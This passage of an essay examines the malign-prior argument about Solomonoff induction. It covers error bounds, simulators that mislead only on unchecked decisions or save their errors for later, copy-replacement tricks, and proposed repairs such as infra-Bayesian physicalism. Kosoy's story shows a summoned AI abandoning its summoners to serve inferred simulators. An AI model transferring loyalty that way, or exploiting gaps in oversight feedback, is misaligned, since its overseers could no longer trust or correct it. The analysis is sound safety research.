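A user of the Solomonoff prior can't use this defence. The hypotheses are programs, and a program doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday. A program that reads its output from a branch starting on Tuesday must still print Monday's data first, or the user will already have discarded it, so its weight was part of the total on Monday. If all the remaining programs predicted on Monday that the user would spend Tuesday thinking about simulators, their relative weights can't change when the user does so.

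Facing an important decision can still be evidence of being in a simulation if it comes as a surprise. Suppose a user gives a probability of 0.1 to being in a simulation whose makers simulate only days with a crucial decision, and thinks that in the real world such a decision comes on one day in a hundred. The probability of facing one today is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. If it comes, the probability of a simulation rises to 0.1/0.109, or about 92 percent, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to zero. But if the decision was scheduled months ago and was certain to come in either case, the user learns nothing when the day arrives. The influence update is legitimate because it compares how well each program fits all the user's data, and counts the importance of the decision only once.

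Thinking about simulators can change someone's mind in another way. The law assumes that people already know everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone new to Christiano's argument doesn't, and may become more confident in simulators by working out a consequence they had missed. Here the argument itself changes their credence, whereas Matolcsi treats the activity of thinking as evidence of where the thinker is. The ideal user, who has the exact values of the prior, has missed no consequences.

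### Programs that stop printing

So far, the user's probabilities for a 0 and a 1 have added up to 1, but with the raw Solomonoff prior they usually don't. Some programs print the data x and then never print anything else, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x), and the missing weight is not assigned to either bit. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post describes a version that counts only programs that halt. It has a similar shortfall because programs that run forever contribute nothing.

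The usual remedy is to normalise the prior by dividing the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 by their sum, but the law can still fail. Matolcsi expects most of the short branches to end once the post is finished. As an extreme case, suppose half the weight after x belongs to programs that simulate Matolcsi up to that moment and then print nothing more, while the other half belongs to programs that carry on. The raw probabilities of a 0 and a 1 then add up to only 0.5, so normalising doubles them. Whichever bit appears, the programs that stopped will lose all their weight because they didn't print it. Their share is certain to fall from 0.5 to zero, which violates the law.

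Before the user makes a prediction, normalising excludes the programs that are about to stop. Among the remaining programs, which will all print at least one more bit, the short simulations have a share of zero both before and after the next bit is observed, so conservation of expected evidence holds exactly.

This can make a lasting difference to what someone believes. Under Nicod's criterion, seeing a black raven is evidence that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, proved that a user of the Solomonoff prior will sometimes see a black raven and become less confident that all ravens are black. With a normalised prior, this doesn't break the law, provided that some other observation, such as a white shoe, would have raised the user's confidence. They also showed that on any computable infinite sequence of observations in which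 every raven is black, the user's belief in the hypothesis falls infinitely often with the raw prior but only finitely often with the normalised prior. They conclude that we should give up Nicod's criterion and keep Solomonoff induction.

Normalising doesn't protect the user from the simulators in the standard argument. It removes programs that don't output a next bit, but the simulators' programs have to output one to steer the user's next prediction, so they remain.

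## Does more data remove the simulators?

Solomonoff's error bound limits how many mistakes the prior can make about data from a computable source, so it seems that a user who keeps supplying data should eventually get rid of any simulators who mislead them. Whether this works depends on exactly what the bound limits.

### What the bound guarantees

The usual measure of a prediction is its log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to what then happened loses log₂(1/p) bits.

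Suppose the data comes from a computable source μ, deterministic or probabilistic, with description length K. Over any amount of data, the prior's total log loss is at most about K bits more than that of someone who knew μ from the start.

The proof is short. In Levin's version, M is a weighted sum of all the possible sources, and μ has a weight of about 2^(−K). None of the terms is negative, so leaving out all the others can only reduce the total:

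M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x).

This property, which Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls dominance, is all the proof needs. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/M(x)) − log₂(1/μ(x)) ≤ K.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so log₂(1/M(x)) is the prior's total loss over those bits, and log₂(1/μ(x)) is the total loss of someone who knows the source. The length of x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same however much data there is.

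If the source is deterministic, someone who knows it loses nothing, so the prior's total loss is at most K bits. The prior loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most K times, or 4,000 times for the 4,000-bit honest program in the earlier example. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first bound of this kind 14 years after his original theory. That bound limits the total squared difference between the prior's probabilities and the true ones. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that no predictor can do much better on binary data, because each observation reveals at most one bit about the source and a predictor has to learn the source before it can predict reliably.

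These limits are small compared with the amount of data. Steiner's observer perceives ten million bits per second, so even an honest program of 100 million bits is only as long as the data from ten seconds of perception. Over 80 years, at most about one prediction in a hundred million could be badly wrong.

But the bound doesn't identify which predictions will be wrong. As Chernov and colleagues point out, the prior covers so many sources that nothing useful can be said about its accuracy at a particular moment. They give the example of a source that prints l zeros and then ones forever. After l zeros, the prior gives the switch to ones a probability of only roughly 2^(−K(l)), where K(l) is the description length of l. The source takes about K(l) bits to describe, so the prior incurs nearly all its permitted loss on a single bit. For each source of this kind, the predictions are good from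 some point on, but no amount of data is enough for all of them, because after any number of zeros there is a source that switches to ones at the next bit.

The bound also doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Hutter proves a separate bound on the losses from acting on the prior's predictions, if the loss from each decision lies between 0 and 1. If someone who knew the source could avoid all loss, the user's total loss is at most 2K ln 2, or about 1.39K. The scale has to include the worst decision the user could make. If losing control of a planet counts as a loss of 1, the bound for a 4,000-bit source permits more than 5,000 such losses.

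### Saving the errors for later

Suppose the simulators have a 20-bit lead over the honest program, or odds of about a million to one, and both have predicted every bit correctly so far. The user now faces an important decision. The next bit will be a 0, but the simulators want the user to expect a 1.

If all of their programs printed a 1, the 0 would eliminate every one of them. They can avoid this by acting only with some probability, so that programs with 99 percent of their weight print a 1 and the rest print a 0. When the 0 appears, it eliminates the first group, and the simulators' weight falls by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. They can do this three times before the odds are roughly even:

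| Misleading prediction | Simulators' odds beforehand | Probability the user gives to what then happens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1.0% |
| Second | 10,486 to 1 | 1.0% |
| Third | 105 to 1 | 1.9% |
| Fourth | 1.05 to 1 | 49% |

The user could receive a billion more bits between the first misleading prediction and the second without changing the odds between the simulators' program and the honest one, as long as the simulators copied every bit correctly. The bound on the user's loss still holds. At the first decision the honest program has about a millionth of the weight, so the bound limits the user's loss from then on to about 20 bits, but the simulators can choose when to cause that loss.

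The simulators can mislead the user more often if the user acts on lower probabilities. Suppose the user will act on any probability of a 1 above 30 percent. The simulators then need to give only slightly more than 30 percent to the false outcome, which reduces their lead by about half a bit each time, so a 20-bit lead is enough for 38 misleading predictions. In the earlier example, where the simulators' program was 1,000 bits shorter than the honest one, they could give 1 percent to the truth about 150 times.

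### Decisions that nobody checks

In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth, another contributor to LessWrong, argued that the prior's guarantees should make us suspicious of the whole argument. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* relies on the no free lunch theorem, but Wentworth replied that the guarantees rule out more than that theorem does. With enough data, no computable method predicts better than the prior in any computable world. So simulators that keep making false predictions will eventually lose their influence, even in the worlds they care about. Wentworth concluded that the problem must disappear if we give the prior enough data before querying it, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

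Wentworth made an exception for worlds that depend on the prior's own output. The guarantee requires a computable source, and such worlds generally aren't computable. For example, someone could look up the prior's prediction for each bit and then produce whichever bit was assigned the lower probability. The prior would lose at least 1 bit each time, so its total loss would grow without limit. Wentworth did not consider the exception minor, because people do act on predictions. He took it to show that the prior is malign only in certain environments, and expected a better theory of reasoners who are part of the world they reason about to remove the problem.

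But the guarantee weakens gradually. If the prior affects the world only through ten one-bit answers, the honest program can store them, as in Steiner's example, and the limit on the total loss rises by only about ten bits. In the world that always does the opposite, the limit rises by one bit at every step, indefinitely.

Giving the prior more data before the first question helps less than Wentworth suggests. Simulators who reproduce the user's world also reproduce the user's preparations, and can copy the data correctly until the first question that matters. If the user waits another year before asking, the simulators who want to influence this more patient user will wait another year too. The guarantee applies to each world separately, but a user deciding how long to wait needs an amount of data that is enough in every world they might be in.

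Christiano replied to Wentworth that the prior could still be malign if the user gets no feedback on some important decisions and the simulators can recognise which ones. The simulators could then mislead the user on those decisions alone. The error bound adds up losses only on data that the user observes, so unchecked predictions don't count towards it, and the simulators could mislead the user a thousand times and still have their 20-bit lead.

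He agreed that if the user gets feedback on every important decision, and has time to recover from a catastrophe, it doesn't matter much whether the prior is malign. But he did not see how a better treatment of self-reference would solve the problem, since replacing the Solomonoff prior with a reflective oracle seemed to leave it unchanged. He also thought that someone in a computable universe who estimated features of the prior by mathematical reasoning would be similarly vulnerable.

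Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but thought catastrophes were irrelevant. He thought it mattered only whether the user can tell which decision is right. If so, the user can include decisions of that kind in the data beforehand, and simulators who answer them wrongly will lose weight. Christiano replied that the user also has to find the relevant cases in advance. Otherwise the first such case could be fatal, even if the right decision were obvious to everyone afterwards.

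Partial feedback helps only if the simulators can't predict it. Suppose the user eventually learns the truth about one important question in ten. If the simulators don't know which one, they lose an average of 0.66 bits each time they mislead the user, instead of 6.6, so they can do it about 30 times before the odds are even. If they do know, they can answer that question correctly and mislead the user on the other nine indefinitely. Simulators who can run the user's world beyond the decision could look ahead to see whether anyone checks the answer.

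Leike and Hutter prove something similar about AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal prior over environments to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to an environment where the agent receives no further reward once it departs from a certain fixed policy. While the agent follows the policy, this environment looks exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments, so no amount of data changes its weight.

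Suppose the agent assigns about 99 percent probability to the environment with the rule. It then expects breaking the rule to earn at most about 1 percent of the maximum reward. As long as it expects slightly more than that from following the policy, it will never break the rule, and so never find out whether the punishment is real. The agent still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it can be permanently wrong about the results of actions it doesn't take.

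In the earlier post *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Wyeth calls Christiano's argument an unnecessarily complicated example of how bad priors can prevent exploration. The comparison fits simulators who threaten the user better than those who promise a reward. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that a user who does what the simulators want and gets no reward has learned something, whereas a threat can remain credible for longer, as in the example of the collapsing vacuum. Another commenter replies that the broken promise may also come too late, after the user has done something irreversible, such as handing over all power.

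### What an uneventful history shows

More data also counts against simulators who would sometimes interfere in ways the user could see, because each time nothing happens is evidence that the world is real. Suppose the user favours the simulation hypothesis by 4 to 1 and expects simulators to intervene at 10 percent of important moments. Each such moment then has a 90 percent chance of passing without intervention in a simulation and a 100 percent chance in the real world, so each one that does multiplies the odds by 0.9. After 13 of them, the odds still slightly favour simulation, at 1.02 to 1. After 14, they are 0.92 to 1, and the user should think the world is more likely to be real.

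Each quiet moment reduces the simulators' lead by only 0.15 bits, so a larger lead lasts much longer. A 20-bit lead takes 132 quiet moments to overturn, and the 40-bit lead that Wei Dai's trillion copies would provide takes 264. If the simulators intervene at only 1 percent of important moments, a lead of just 4 to 1 lasts for 137 quiet moments.

The user probably doesn't know how often the simulators would intervene. Wyeth's first response to Christiano, in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, was that any departure from ordinary physics would look less and less likely over time, much as in Laplace's rule. This rule treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand, and after n moments without an intervention it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an intervention at the next moment. Hutter recalls that Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and calculated a 1 in 1,826,215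 chance that the sun would not rise tomorrow.

Under the same assumption, the chance that a simulation stays quiet for n moments in a row is 1/(n + 1). Three quiet moments therefore reduce odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a simulation to even, because simulators who intervene often would probably have done so by then. But a 20-bit lead lasts for more than a million quiet moments, because even that many are hardly any evidence against simulators who intervene less than once in a million moments.

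In reply to Wyeth, Wei Dai argued that the simulators could prevent this decline. After an intervention, they could let the simulation run for a while, then stop it and use the computing power to start a new one from the latest undisturbed state. This would keep the number of undisturbed simulations constant, so the user could never conclude from a history without interventions that most of them were gone.

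Suppose the honest program has as much weight as 10 simulated copies. The simulators keep 40 copies running, interfere with 4 of them at each important moment and replace those 4. After 100 important moments with no interference in the observed data, the odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of the simulators. If they instead interfered with a tenth of the remaining copies each time and replaced none, the odds would be about 9,400 to 1 in favour of the honest program.

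But the odds fall even with replacements, because a replacement's weight counts from the beginning, like that of Matolcsi's short branches. The simulators need 440 copies over the 100 moments, which puts the initial odds at 44 to 1. Keeping the odds at 4 to 1 until the end therefore takes 11 times as many copies, a factor of only about 3.5 bits. So Wei Dai's method is very effective, provided that the pointers to the later copies are as short as the pointers to the first.

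The pointers can't all be equally short if the simulators keep replacing copies forever, because the pointers' weights add up to at most 1. The weight of the simulations that have yet to intervene must therefore shrink towards zero. But if each copy's weight depends on how simple it is to describe when that copy intervenes, the remaining weight shrinks at a slower rate than any algorithm could calculate.

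Wyeth's later argument, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, also relies on simple descriptions. Wyeth suggests that the pivotal moments in a world's history have short descriptions, and that one could even define them that way. Fewer than 2^20 moments (about a million) have a description shorter than 20 bits, so such moments must become rare in a long enough history. The user should then eventually learn that they are not in a simulation where someone intervenes at pivotal moments. Wyeth finds this fairly conclusive but does not think it answers Christiano, because description lengths grow so slowly that fear of the simulators could influence the user for many years.

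Steiner's observer perceives about 10^16 bits in a lifetime. Hutter gives a standard upper bound, under which describing any position in a sequence of that length takes at most about 65 bits, plus a constant. So simulators with a 100-bit lead would probably still be ahead at any moment in the observer's life, even if their program had to specify the moment of intervention separately.

If pivotal moments become rare, the user also has fewer chances to observe that nothing happened. Suppose they come on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At the 10 percent rate, overturning odds of 4 to 1 would take 14 pivotal moments, and the fourteenth comes on day 8,192, after more than 22 years. Overturning a 20-bit lead would take 132 moments, the last of which comes on day 2^131.

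All these calculations assume that the simulators would have intervened by now and that the user would have noticed. That is reasonable for simulators who want to affect a civilisation's whole history, but not for those in the standard argument, who copy the data until someone uses the prior to make a decision the simulators care about. If the user has never made such a decision, these simulators were as certain as the honest program to reproduce the data so far, so the lack of any intervention is no evidence against them.

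## Is the fault in the prior, and can it be mended?

Simulators who hold most of the prior's weight can change a user's decision without necessarily attacking anyone. People who carry umbrellas because of an accurate rain forecast haven't been manipulated. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth recalls taking this view of the simulators. The Solomonoff prior seemed to Wyeth to be the proper way to weigh hypotheses, so its probabilities ought to track reality. If it gave a high probability to simulators who were about to interfere, the user should take that possibility just as seriously.

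Wyeth gave up this view after a conference on agent foundations, where Sam Eisenstat, one of several people who discussed the argument with Wyeth, found an explanation that worked. Anyone who consults a prior knows, before any data arrive, that a brain or a computer is doing the consulting. Solomonoff's formula leaves this out, so the prior does not assign a high probability to its "running on a computer", as Wyeth puts it.

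This is why an honest program needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a thinking being, while simulators who serve only decision-makers avoid most of those bits. A user who took its own existence for granted from the start would not count them. If there are 60 such bits, a user who does count them gives the simulators an advantage of up to 60 bits for explaining a fact that needed no explanation.

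That part of the simulators' weight is an error, but the rest may not be. Wei Dai's trillion physical copies of a planet all contain a thinking user, so a user who took full account of the fact that they think would still have to count them. Wyeth concludes only that once we know the prior leaves out something we are sure of, we should expect that somebody could exploit the gap, even before we know how.

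### The summoned being

Kosoy had reached a similar diagnosis in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, where she illustrates it with a story. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world from the creatures of the Abyss. The being wakes up with no memories and a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands physics well enough to save the world easily, but it keeps wondering why it woke up as the Holy One and not as a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea.

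The being wants a theory that explains its own observations, which depend on who it is as well as on the laws of the world. So it develops what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilisations want. It discovers that many of these civilisations would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view and record the result somewhere easy to describe. The simulation hypothesis explains very well why the being is the Holy One, though it doesn't explain the world's laws particularly well. The being concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

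According to Kosoy, the argument requires three things: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations and actions, and enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology. It doesn't require the reasoner to run every program. She argues that every powerful reasoner needs the preference for simplicity, and that relying on a reasoner being too weak for metacosmology is dangerous because that protection disappears as the reasoner improves. She therefore wants to change how the hypotheses refer to the reasoner.

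In 2022, in episode *14* of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, she suggested how much the simulators might save by choosing their own output channel. No elegant equation translates quantum fields into the pixels of a particular camera, so she expects the honest program's bridge rule to be monstrous. The simulators can write the same pixels into their own equivalent of electron spins. If this saves them 100 bits, the odds move in their favour by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. (The worked comparison of program lengths set this saving to zero, because nobody has measured it.)

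Bridge rules cause trouble even without simulators. Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over the camera, so that every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. To a physicist this is absurd, because the laws of nature would have to single out one camera on one planet. But a program that already produces the pixels needs only a short extra instruction to test whether they are all black. If the whole addition takes 20 bits, the absurd hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of the sensible one, which is far more than it should.

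Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, told Kosoy that these looked like strange failures produced by strange reasoning. He said people usually have several motives that favor the same action. Someone in the being's position would want to help the chief wizard, help their summoner and save the world, and if these motives conflicted, they would side with the person standing in front of them. Byrnes was confident that no argument from metacosmology could get him to stab his family. Kosoy asked him to suppose he had become highly confident that stabbing them would send them all to heaven and that refusing would send them to hell. She pointed out that surgeons cut people open for their own good, and that people have done terrible things because they believed gods would reward them.

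Byrnes found it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent sure of any such argument, because he would always wonder whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about. He also asked why a machine with priors like Kosoy's wouldn't resist the simulators as well as she does. Kosoy answered that she resists them only because she doesn't know any metacosmology. If it explained the exact values of physical constants and nothing else did, she might well be persuaded. The simulators' case is also strong for the Holy One but weak for a milkmaid, because nobody has a reason to deceive her.

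A person can reasonably share Byrnes's doubt, but it can't protect a user of the exact prior, because the formula has no term for uncertainty about whether programs are the right hypotheses to consider.

Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to an argument for intelligent design. In that argument, it is surprising that you are a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps another thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in you, and you should find out what it wants in case it punishes you. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists" and at first expected Occam's razor to refute it. The natural reply is that only thinking beings can ask the question, so nobody who asks it should be surprised to be able to think. A user of the Solomonoff prior can't give this reply, because the prior doesn't assume that the data came from a thinking being rather than a rock.

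Wyeth also notes that no computer in our universe can calculate the exact prior, so an ideal user should be surprised to find itself inside a robot. A robot would have to approximate the prior, and the argument may or may not apply to the approximation.

### Removing the bridge rules

Kosoy's own remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she and Alexander Appel published in late 2021. The infra-Bayesian part is a way of reasoning about a world too complicated for any of one's hypotheses to describe fully. Instead of a single probability distribution, the reasoner uses a set of them and judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set. For example, someone might understand the even-numbered bits of a sequence but have no idea what produces the odd-numbered ones. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the odd bits anyway, and if these are badly wrong, they can prevent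 the Bayesian from learning the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can avoid this problem by using a set of distributions that makes no assumptions about the odd bits.

The second half, physicalism, removes the bridge rules. Each hypothesis describes a universe from the outside, without mentioning anyone's observations. The user knows its own source code and searches that universe for places where the code is running. The user should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere in a universe, the user can ignore that universe.

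The search replaces the reading rule and the pointer, which made up most of the honest program's length in the worked comparison. If only the laws of physics count towards a hypothesis's length, simulators can no longer gain much by choosing a convenient output channel. Kosoy claims that this takes away the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, not that it eliminates them.

Christiano agreed that the simulators would lose one advantage but didn't think the problem would go away, because they would still benefit from the influence update. Kosoy replied that a smaller lead is easier to guard against. For example, a machine could use a confidence threshold and act only on plans that are acceptable under every hypothesis above a certain weight. She had rejected the same idea when Byrnes suggested that a machine should halt whenever its motives conflict. With bridge rules, the true hypothesis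 has so little weight that it falls below any practical threshold, and a machine that considers hypotheses with even less weight will halt constantly.

Christiano said the malign hypotheses' lead over the true one must be no more than about 30 bits, at which point they have 99.9999999 percent of the weight and the true one has about a billionth. By Xu's figures, the influence update is worth 30 to 40 bits, so it could account for that entire lead even if the hypotheses were otherwise equal. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could still explain better once the bridge rules were gone, since only the laws of physics would remain to be explained. She said that if simulators did account for a constant of nature, it would be rational to believe in them.

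By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Kosoy had moved closer together. Christiano thought that the only hope of ruling out malign hypotheses was to change how the user makes decisions. The user would choose actions for their expected consequences and use induction only as a means to that end. Christiano wrote that malign hypotheses might dominate his predictions about his own experiences without dominating the things he considers morally valuable. Kosoy answered that physicalism already works somewhat like this, because it evaluates whole policies and has no separate step for predicting experiences. If so, much of the protection comes from the decision rule, and it is unclear how much dropping the bridge rules adds.

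Christiano also objected to any repair that simply deletes the simulators. He argued that if the best hypothesis a reasoner can find is an agent much smarter than itself, the reasoner is using its resources badly. Deleting that agent makes the reasoner safer but even less capable. Kosoy disagreed, because the reasoner infers what the simulators would do without having to run them. Christiano accepted that inferring this was better than running them, but he still thought it a bad way to learn about the world, because the reasoner could learn directly whatever the simulators had learned.

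Kosoy also hopes to prove that physicalists in the same universe will agree with one another. Robert Aumann showed in the 1970s that people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. Two reasoners whose hypotheses refer to their own observations don't have the same prior in the relevant sense, so the Holy One can believe in simulators while the milkmaid doesn't. Kosoy expects that a machine and its owner would reach the same conclusion if neither had a privileged point of view. In her exchange with Christiano, she said she didn't yet have a precise statement of this conjecture.

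She allows that some reasoners might discover physicalism without anyone building it in. One of their hypotheses could be a physicalist agent whose goal is to be as successful a hypothesis as possible. She calls this "out of the frying pan and into the fire", because the agent's goals would differ from those of the reasoner that contains it.

### Letting the user make the influence update

If the simulators' remaining advantage is the influence update, the user could try to make the same update. Taylor considers an inductor that updates on the fact that someone is feeding its data to an inductor of exactly this kind. If it ignores unimportant users as the simulators do, the honest programs gain the same factor as the simulators. The simulators' odds then fall to their original share of the prior, which Christiano guessed might be one in a million.

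Taylor worries that this invites what she calls simulation warfare. The new inductor bases its predictions, in effect, on what usually happens next to inductors that have received the same data. Aliens could guess the data, build many such inductors, and feed each of them the data followed by a message of their choice. If they built 999 for every one that humans built, the humans' inductor would give the message a probability of 99.9 percent. Ordinary Solomonoff induction doesn't have this weakness in such a simple form, because it weights places by description length and doesn't count inductors.

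Discounting simulations would not protect the inductor either, since the aliens could use real planets as zoos. Taylor therefore considered weighting each inductor by how much of the universe its decisions affect. An inductor on the original Earth might help decide the future of a billion planets, while one in a zoo affects only the zoo. But this weighting needs a measure, chosen in advance, of how much each part of the universe matters. If the measure overrates some worthless region, the aliens can give their zoos control of that region and regain their influence. Taylor thought it would be very hard to get the measure right before one can do any induction, and Christiano was also pessimistic.

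A commenter pointed out that a user with the right goals wouldn't need a separate measure of importance. Such a user would pay more attention to the original Earth because more depends on what happens there. The commenter added that this only moves the problem to the source of the user's goals. If a machine learns its goals by watching a human teacher, aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can also corrupt its goals.

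The same commenter suggested a partial solution. Since malign hypotheses can disagree with the honest ones only rarely, the machine could learn only from periods on which all the main hypotheses agree, and pursue whatever the teacher is trying to achieve during those periods. Taylor thought this a decent approach for someone content with short-term goals, such as building a better system to take over the task. The machine still wouldn't learn what the teacher ultimately wants.

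### Weighing what is at stake

Matolcsi argues that the fault lies in the question people asked the Oracle, not in the prior. They asked how likely the President was to approve, when they should have asked which decision would do the most good. A simulation of one machine, or even of the whole Earth for a few years, contains very little compared with a real universe whose future is at stake. So even if nearly all Oracles are simulated, a decision matters mainly because of its effects in the real world.

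In the earlier example, war led peace by 0.5 in the probability of real approval. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real Oracle, all rewarding peace, and that the real decision affects a billion planets while each simulated decision affects one. The Oracle recommends peace if it goes by probability, but war if it goes by expected value. In the expected-value calculation, the real world contributes 0.5 × 10^9 in favour of war and the simulations contribute 10^6 in favour of peace, a ratio of 500 to 1. The simulators would need more than 500 million simulations for each real Oracle to change the advice.

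If the simulators also offered a reward of a thousand planets in their own universe with each simulation, the total for peace would rise to 10^9 and peace would win. Matolcsi thinks people should let this offer influence them, because a large reward that the simulators really will deliver is a fair deal, whereas a tiny simulation that tricks people into surrendering is a hack.

One reader objected that calculating the impact of a decision still requires a prior over worlds, which was the original problem. Whether a deal is fair depends on how much weight the simulators' universe deserves. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that if the user's prior is correct, the simulators are offering a fair trade. If it gives too much weight to universes only a few bits simpler than the user's, the simulators can get the user's whole universe for a small share of their own. With an error of 10 bits, they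 would have to give up only about a thousandth of what a fair trade would require.

Wyeth answered that people who believe a prior overrates simulators should be able to choose one that doesn't. That works if they know how much the prior overrates simulators. Matolcsi thinks there may be an objective measure of how real each world is, while the reader who objected thinks choosing a prior is partly up to us, like choosing an ethics. On the second view, it isn't clear what would make a price fair.

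Using expected value also brings back Pascal's mugging, because the size of a promised reward now matters. Christiano's version has a different weakness, which he noted himself. If the user defines what is valuable by predicting what a human would say, the simulators can interfere with that prediction.

### Refusing to give in

In the comments under Wyeth's post, one reader suggests that the malign prior is a problem about decisions more than beliefs, because threats work only on people who might yield to them. The simulators copy a user's data because they expect to gain influence. If the user would never do what they want, the simulators have no reason to copy the data, so their programs never acquire any weight for this user.

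The reader sketches this in symbols. Let O be the user's observations, q the real world, and q_M a world in which simulators M reproduce those observations to influence the user. The simulators are malign if P(q | O) < P(q_M | O). The value of P(q_M | O) depends on how the user decides. If the user ignores M's simulation when deciding, M has no reason to run it and P(q_M | O) falls to zero.

Another commenter asked how the user was supposed to do this, since a decision rule needs a description of the situation, and that description has to come from the user's beliefs. Under malign hypotheses, the user's model of the world begins to predict that most of the available actions will end in disaster, which doesn't look to the user like a threat from anyone. People can't decide to ignore their beliefs because those beliefs are malign, since that would be another belief. The first reader replied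 that the user should reason about what would follow if its own decision procedure were different, but admitted that nobody has a formal theory of such reasoning.

The objection is strongest where the simulators make no threat. They may only need the user to expect a 1 when the next bit will be a 0. A user who refuses to act on predictions that simulators might have chosen would have to ignore every important prediction, including a true warning that a dam is about to burst. The policy also deters only simulators who know about it. Simulators who reason about users in general, and expect most of them to be naive, would give everyone the same false predictions.

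### Choosing the machine at random

Xu suggests an addition that needs no new theory, which is to let very precise historical data determine the user's reference machine. The simulators gain much of their influence update by serving users whose machine gives the simulators' universe a short program. To find out which machine this user has, they would have to reproduce that history exactly. If they can't, no particular civilisation has a special reason to care about this user. On Xu's figures, the simulators would lose the 20 to 30 bits that come from the choice of machine but keep the 10 bits that come from the importance of the decision.

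Xu points out that this assumes exact simulation is difficult for every civilisation that matters, and that the civilisations can't divide the possible machines among themselves and share what they gain.

The first assumption is the weaker of the two. In the standard argument, the simulators have to match the user's recorded data bit for bit. Those who do so by running the user's universe exactly will see which machine the user chose, and can then decide whether this user is worth targeting. Randomisation would stop simulators who rely on general reasoning or rough models, but many of those would already have lost their weight by getting the data wrong. Choosing a machine at random also carries its own risk, because some machines give bad predictions for a very long time even without simulators.

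### What has been formalised

Several of these repairs require a user who is part of the world it is predicting, and two 2025 papers worked on the mathematics of such users. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts from AIXI, which treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. The most direct repair is to have the agent use the universal prior to predict its actions and observations as a single sequence.

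They prove that this can fail even in a very simple environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the joint probability that the agent assigns to the correct observations shrinks towards zero. If the agent normalises its predictions, it does eventually learn any deterministic environment. The failure needs actions chosen to cause it, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. They prefer versions of AIXI that use reflective oracles, and they leave infra-Bayesian physicalism outside the scope of the paper.

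Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that covers the agent's own behaviour as well as its surroundings, and simpler universes get more weight. It is hard to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, because it contains the agent, which is reasoning about all the hypotheses, and perhaps other agents doing the same. They solve this by proving that there is a predictor that can consistently predict universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. An agent whose hypotheses include the true universe will then come to predict both itself and any other agents correctly.

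This deals with the difficulty Wentworth raised about worlds that depend on the prior's own output. Wentworth expected the simulators to disappear once someone had solved it, but the paper doesn't include malign priors in its formal goals or its list of limitations, and its results give little reason to share that expectation. A universe in this framework is a probability distribution over one agent's history of actions and observations, so the hypotheses still refer directly to what the agent does and sees. The class includes every computable distribution of this kind, including those that simulators produce, and all three of Kosoy's conditions still hold.

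The paper comes closest to the subject when it discusses dogmatic beliefs like the one Leike and Hutter constructed for AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs under which following that policy is the agent's best response. They warn that embedded agents may be more prone to such traps than AIXI, because an embedded agent can treat its own disobedience as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. This way of reasoning would help simulators who wanted to control an agent through threats.

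The framework may even make the simulators' work easier, because simulators in one of the new universes could consult the same predictor as the user. The framework assumes that all agents consult the same oracle, which the paper lists as a limitation. In the ordinary Solomonoff prior, simulators live in computable universes and have no such oracle, which is why nostalgebraist doubted that they could understand their users and Wyeth doubted that they could coordinate with their rivals.
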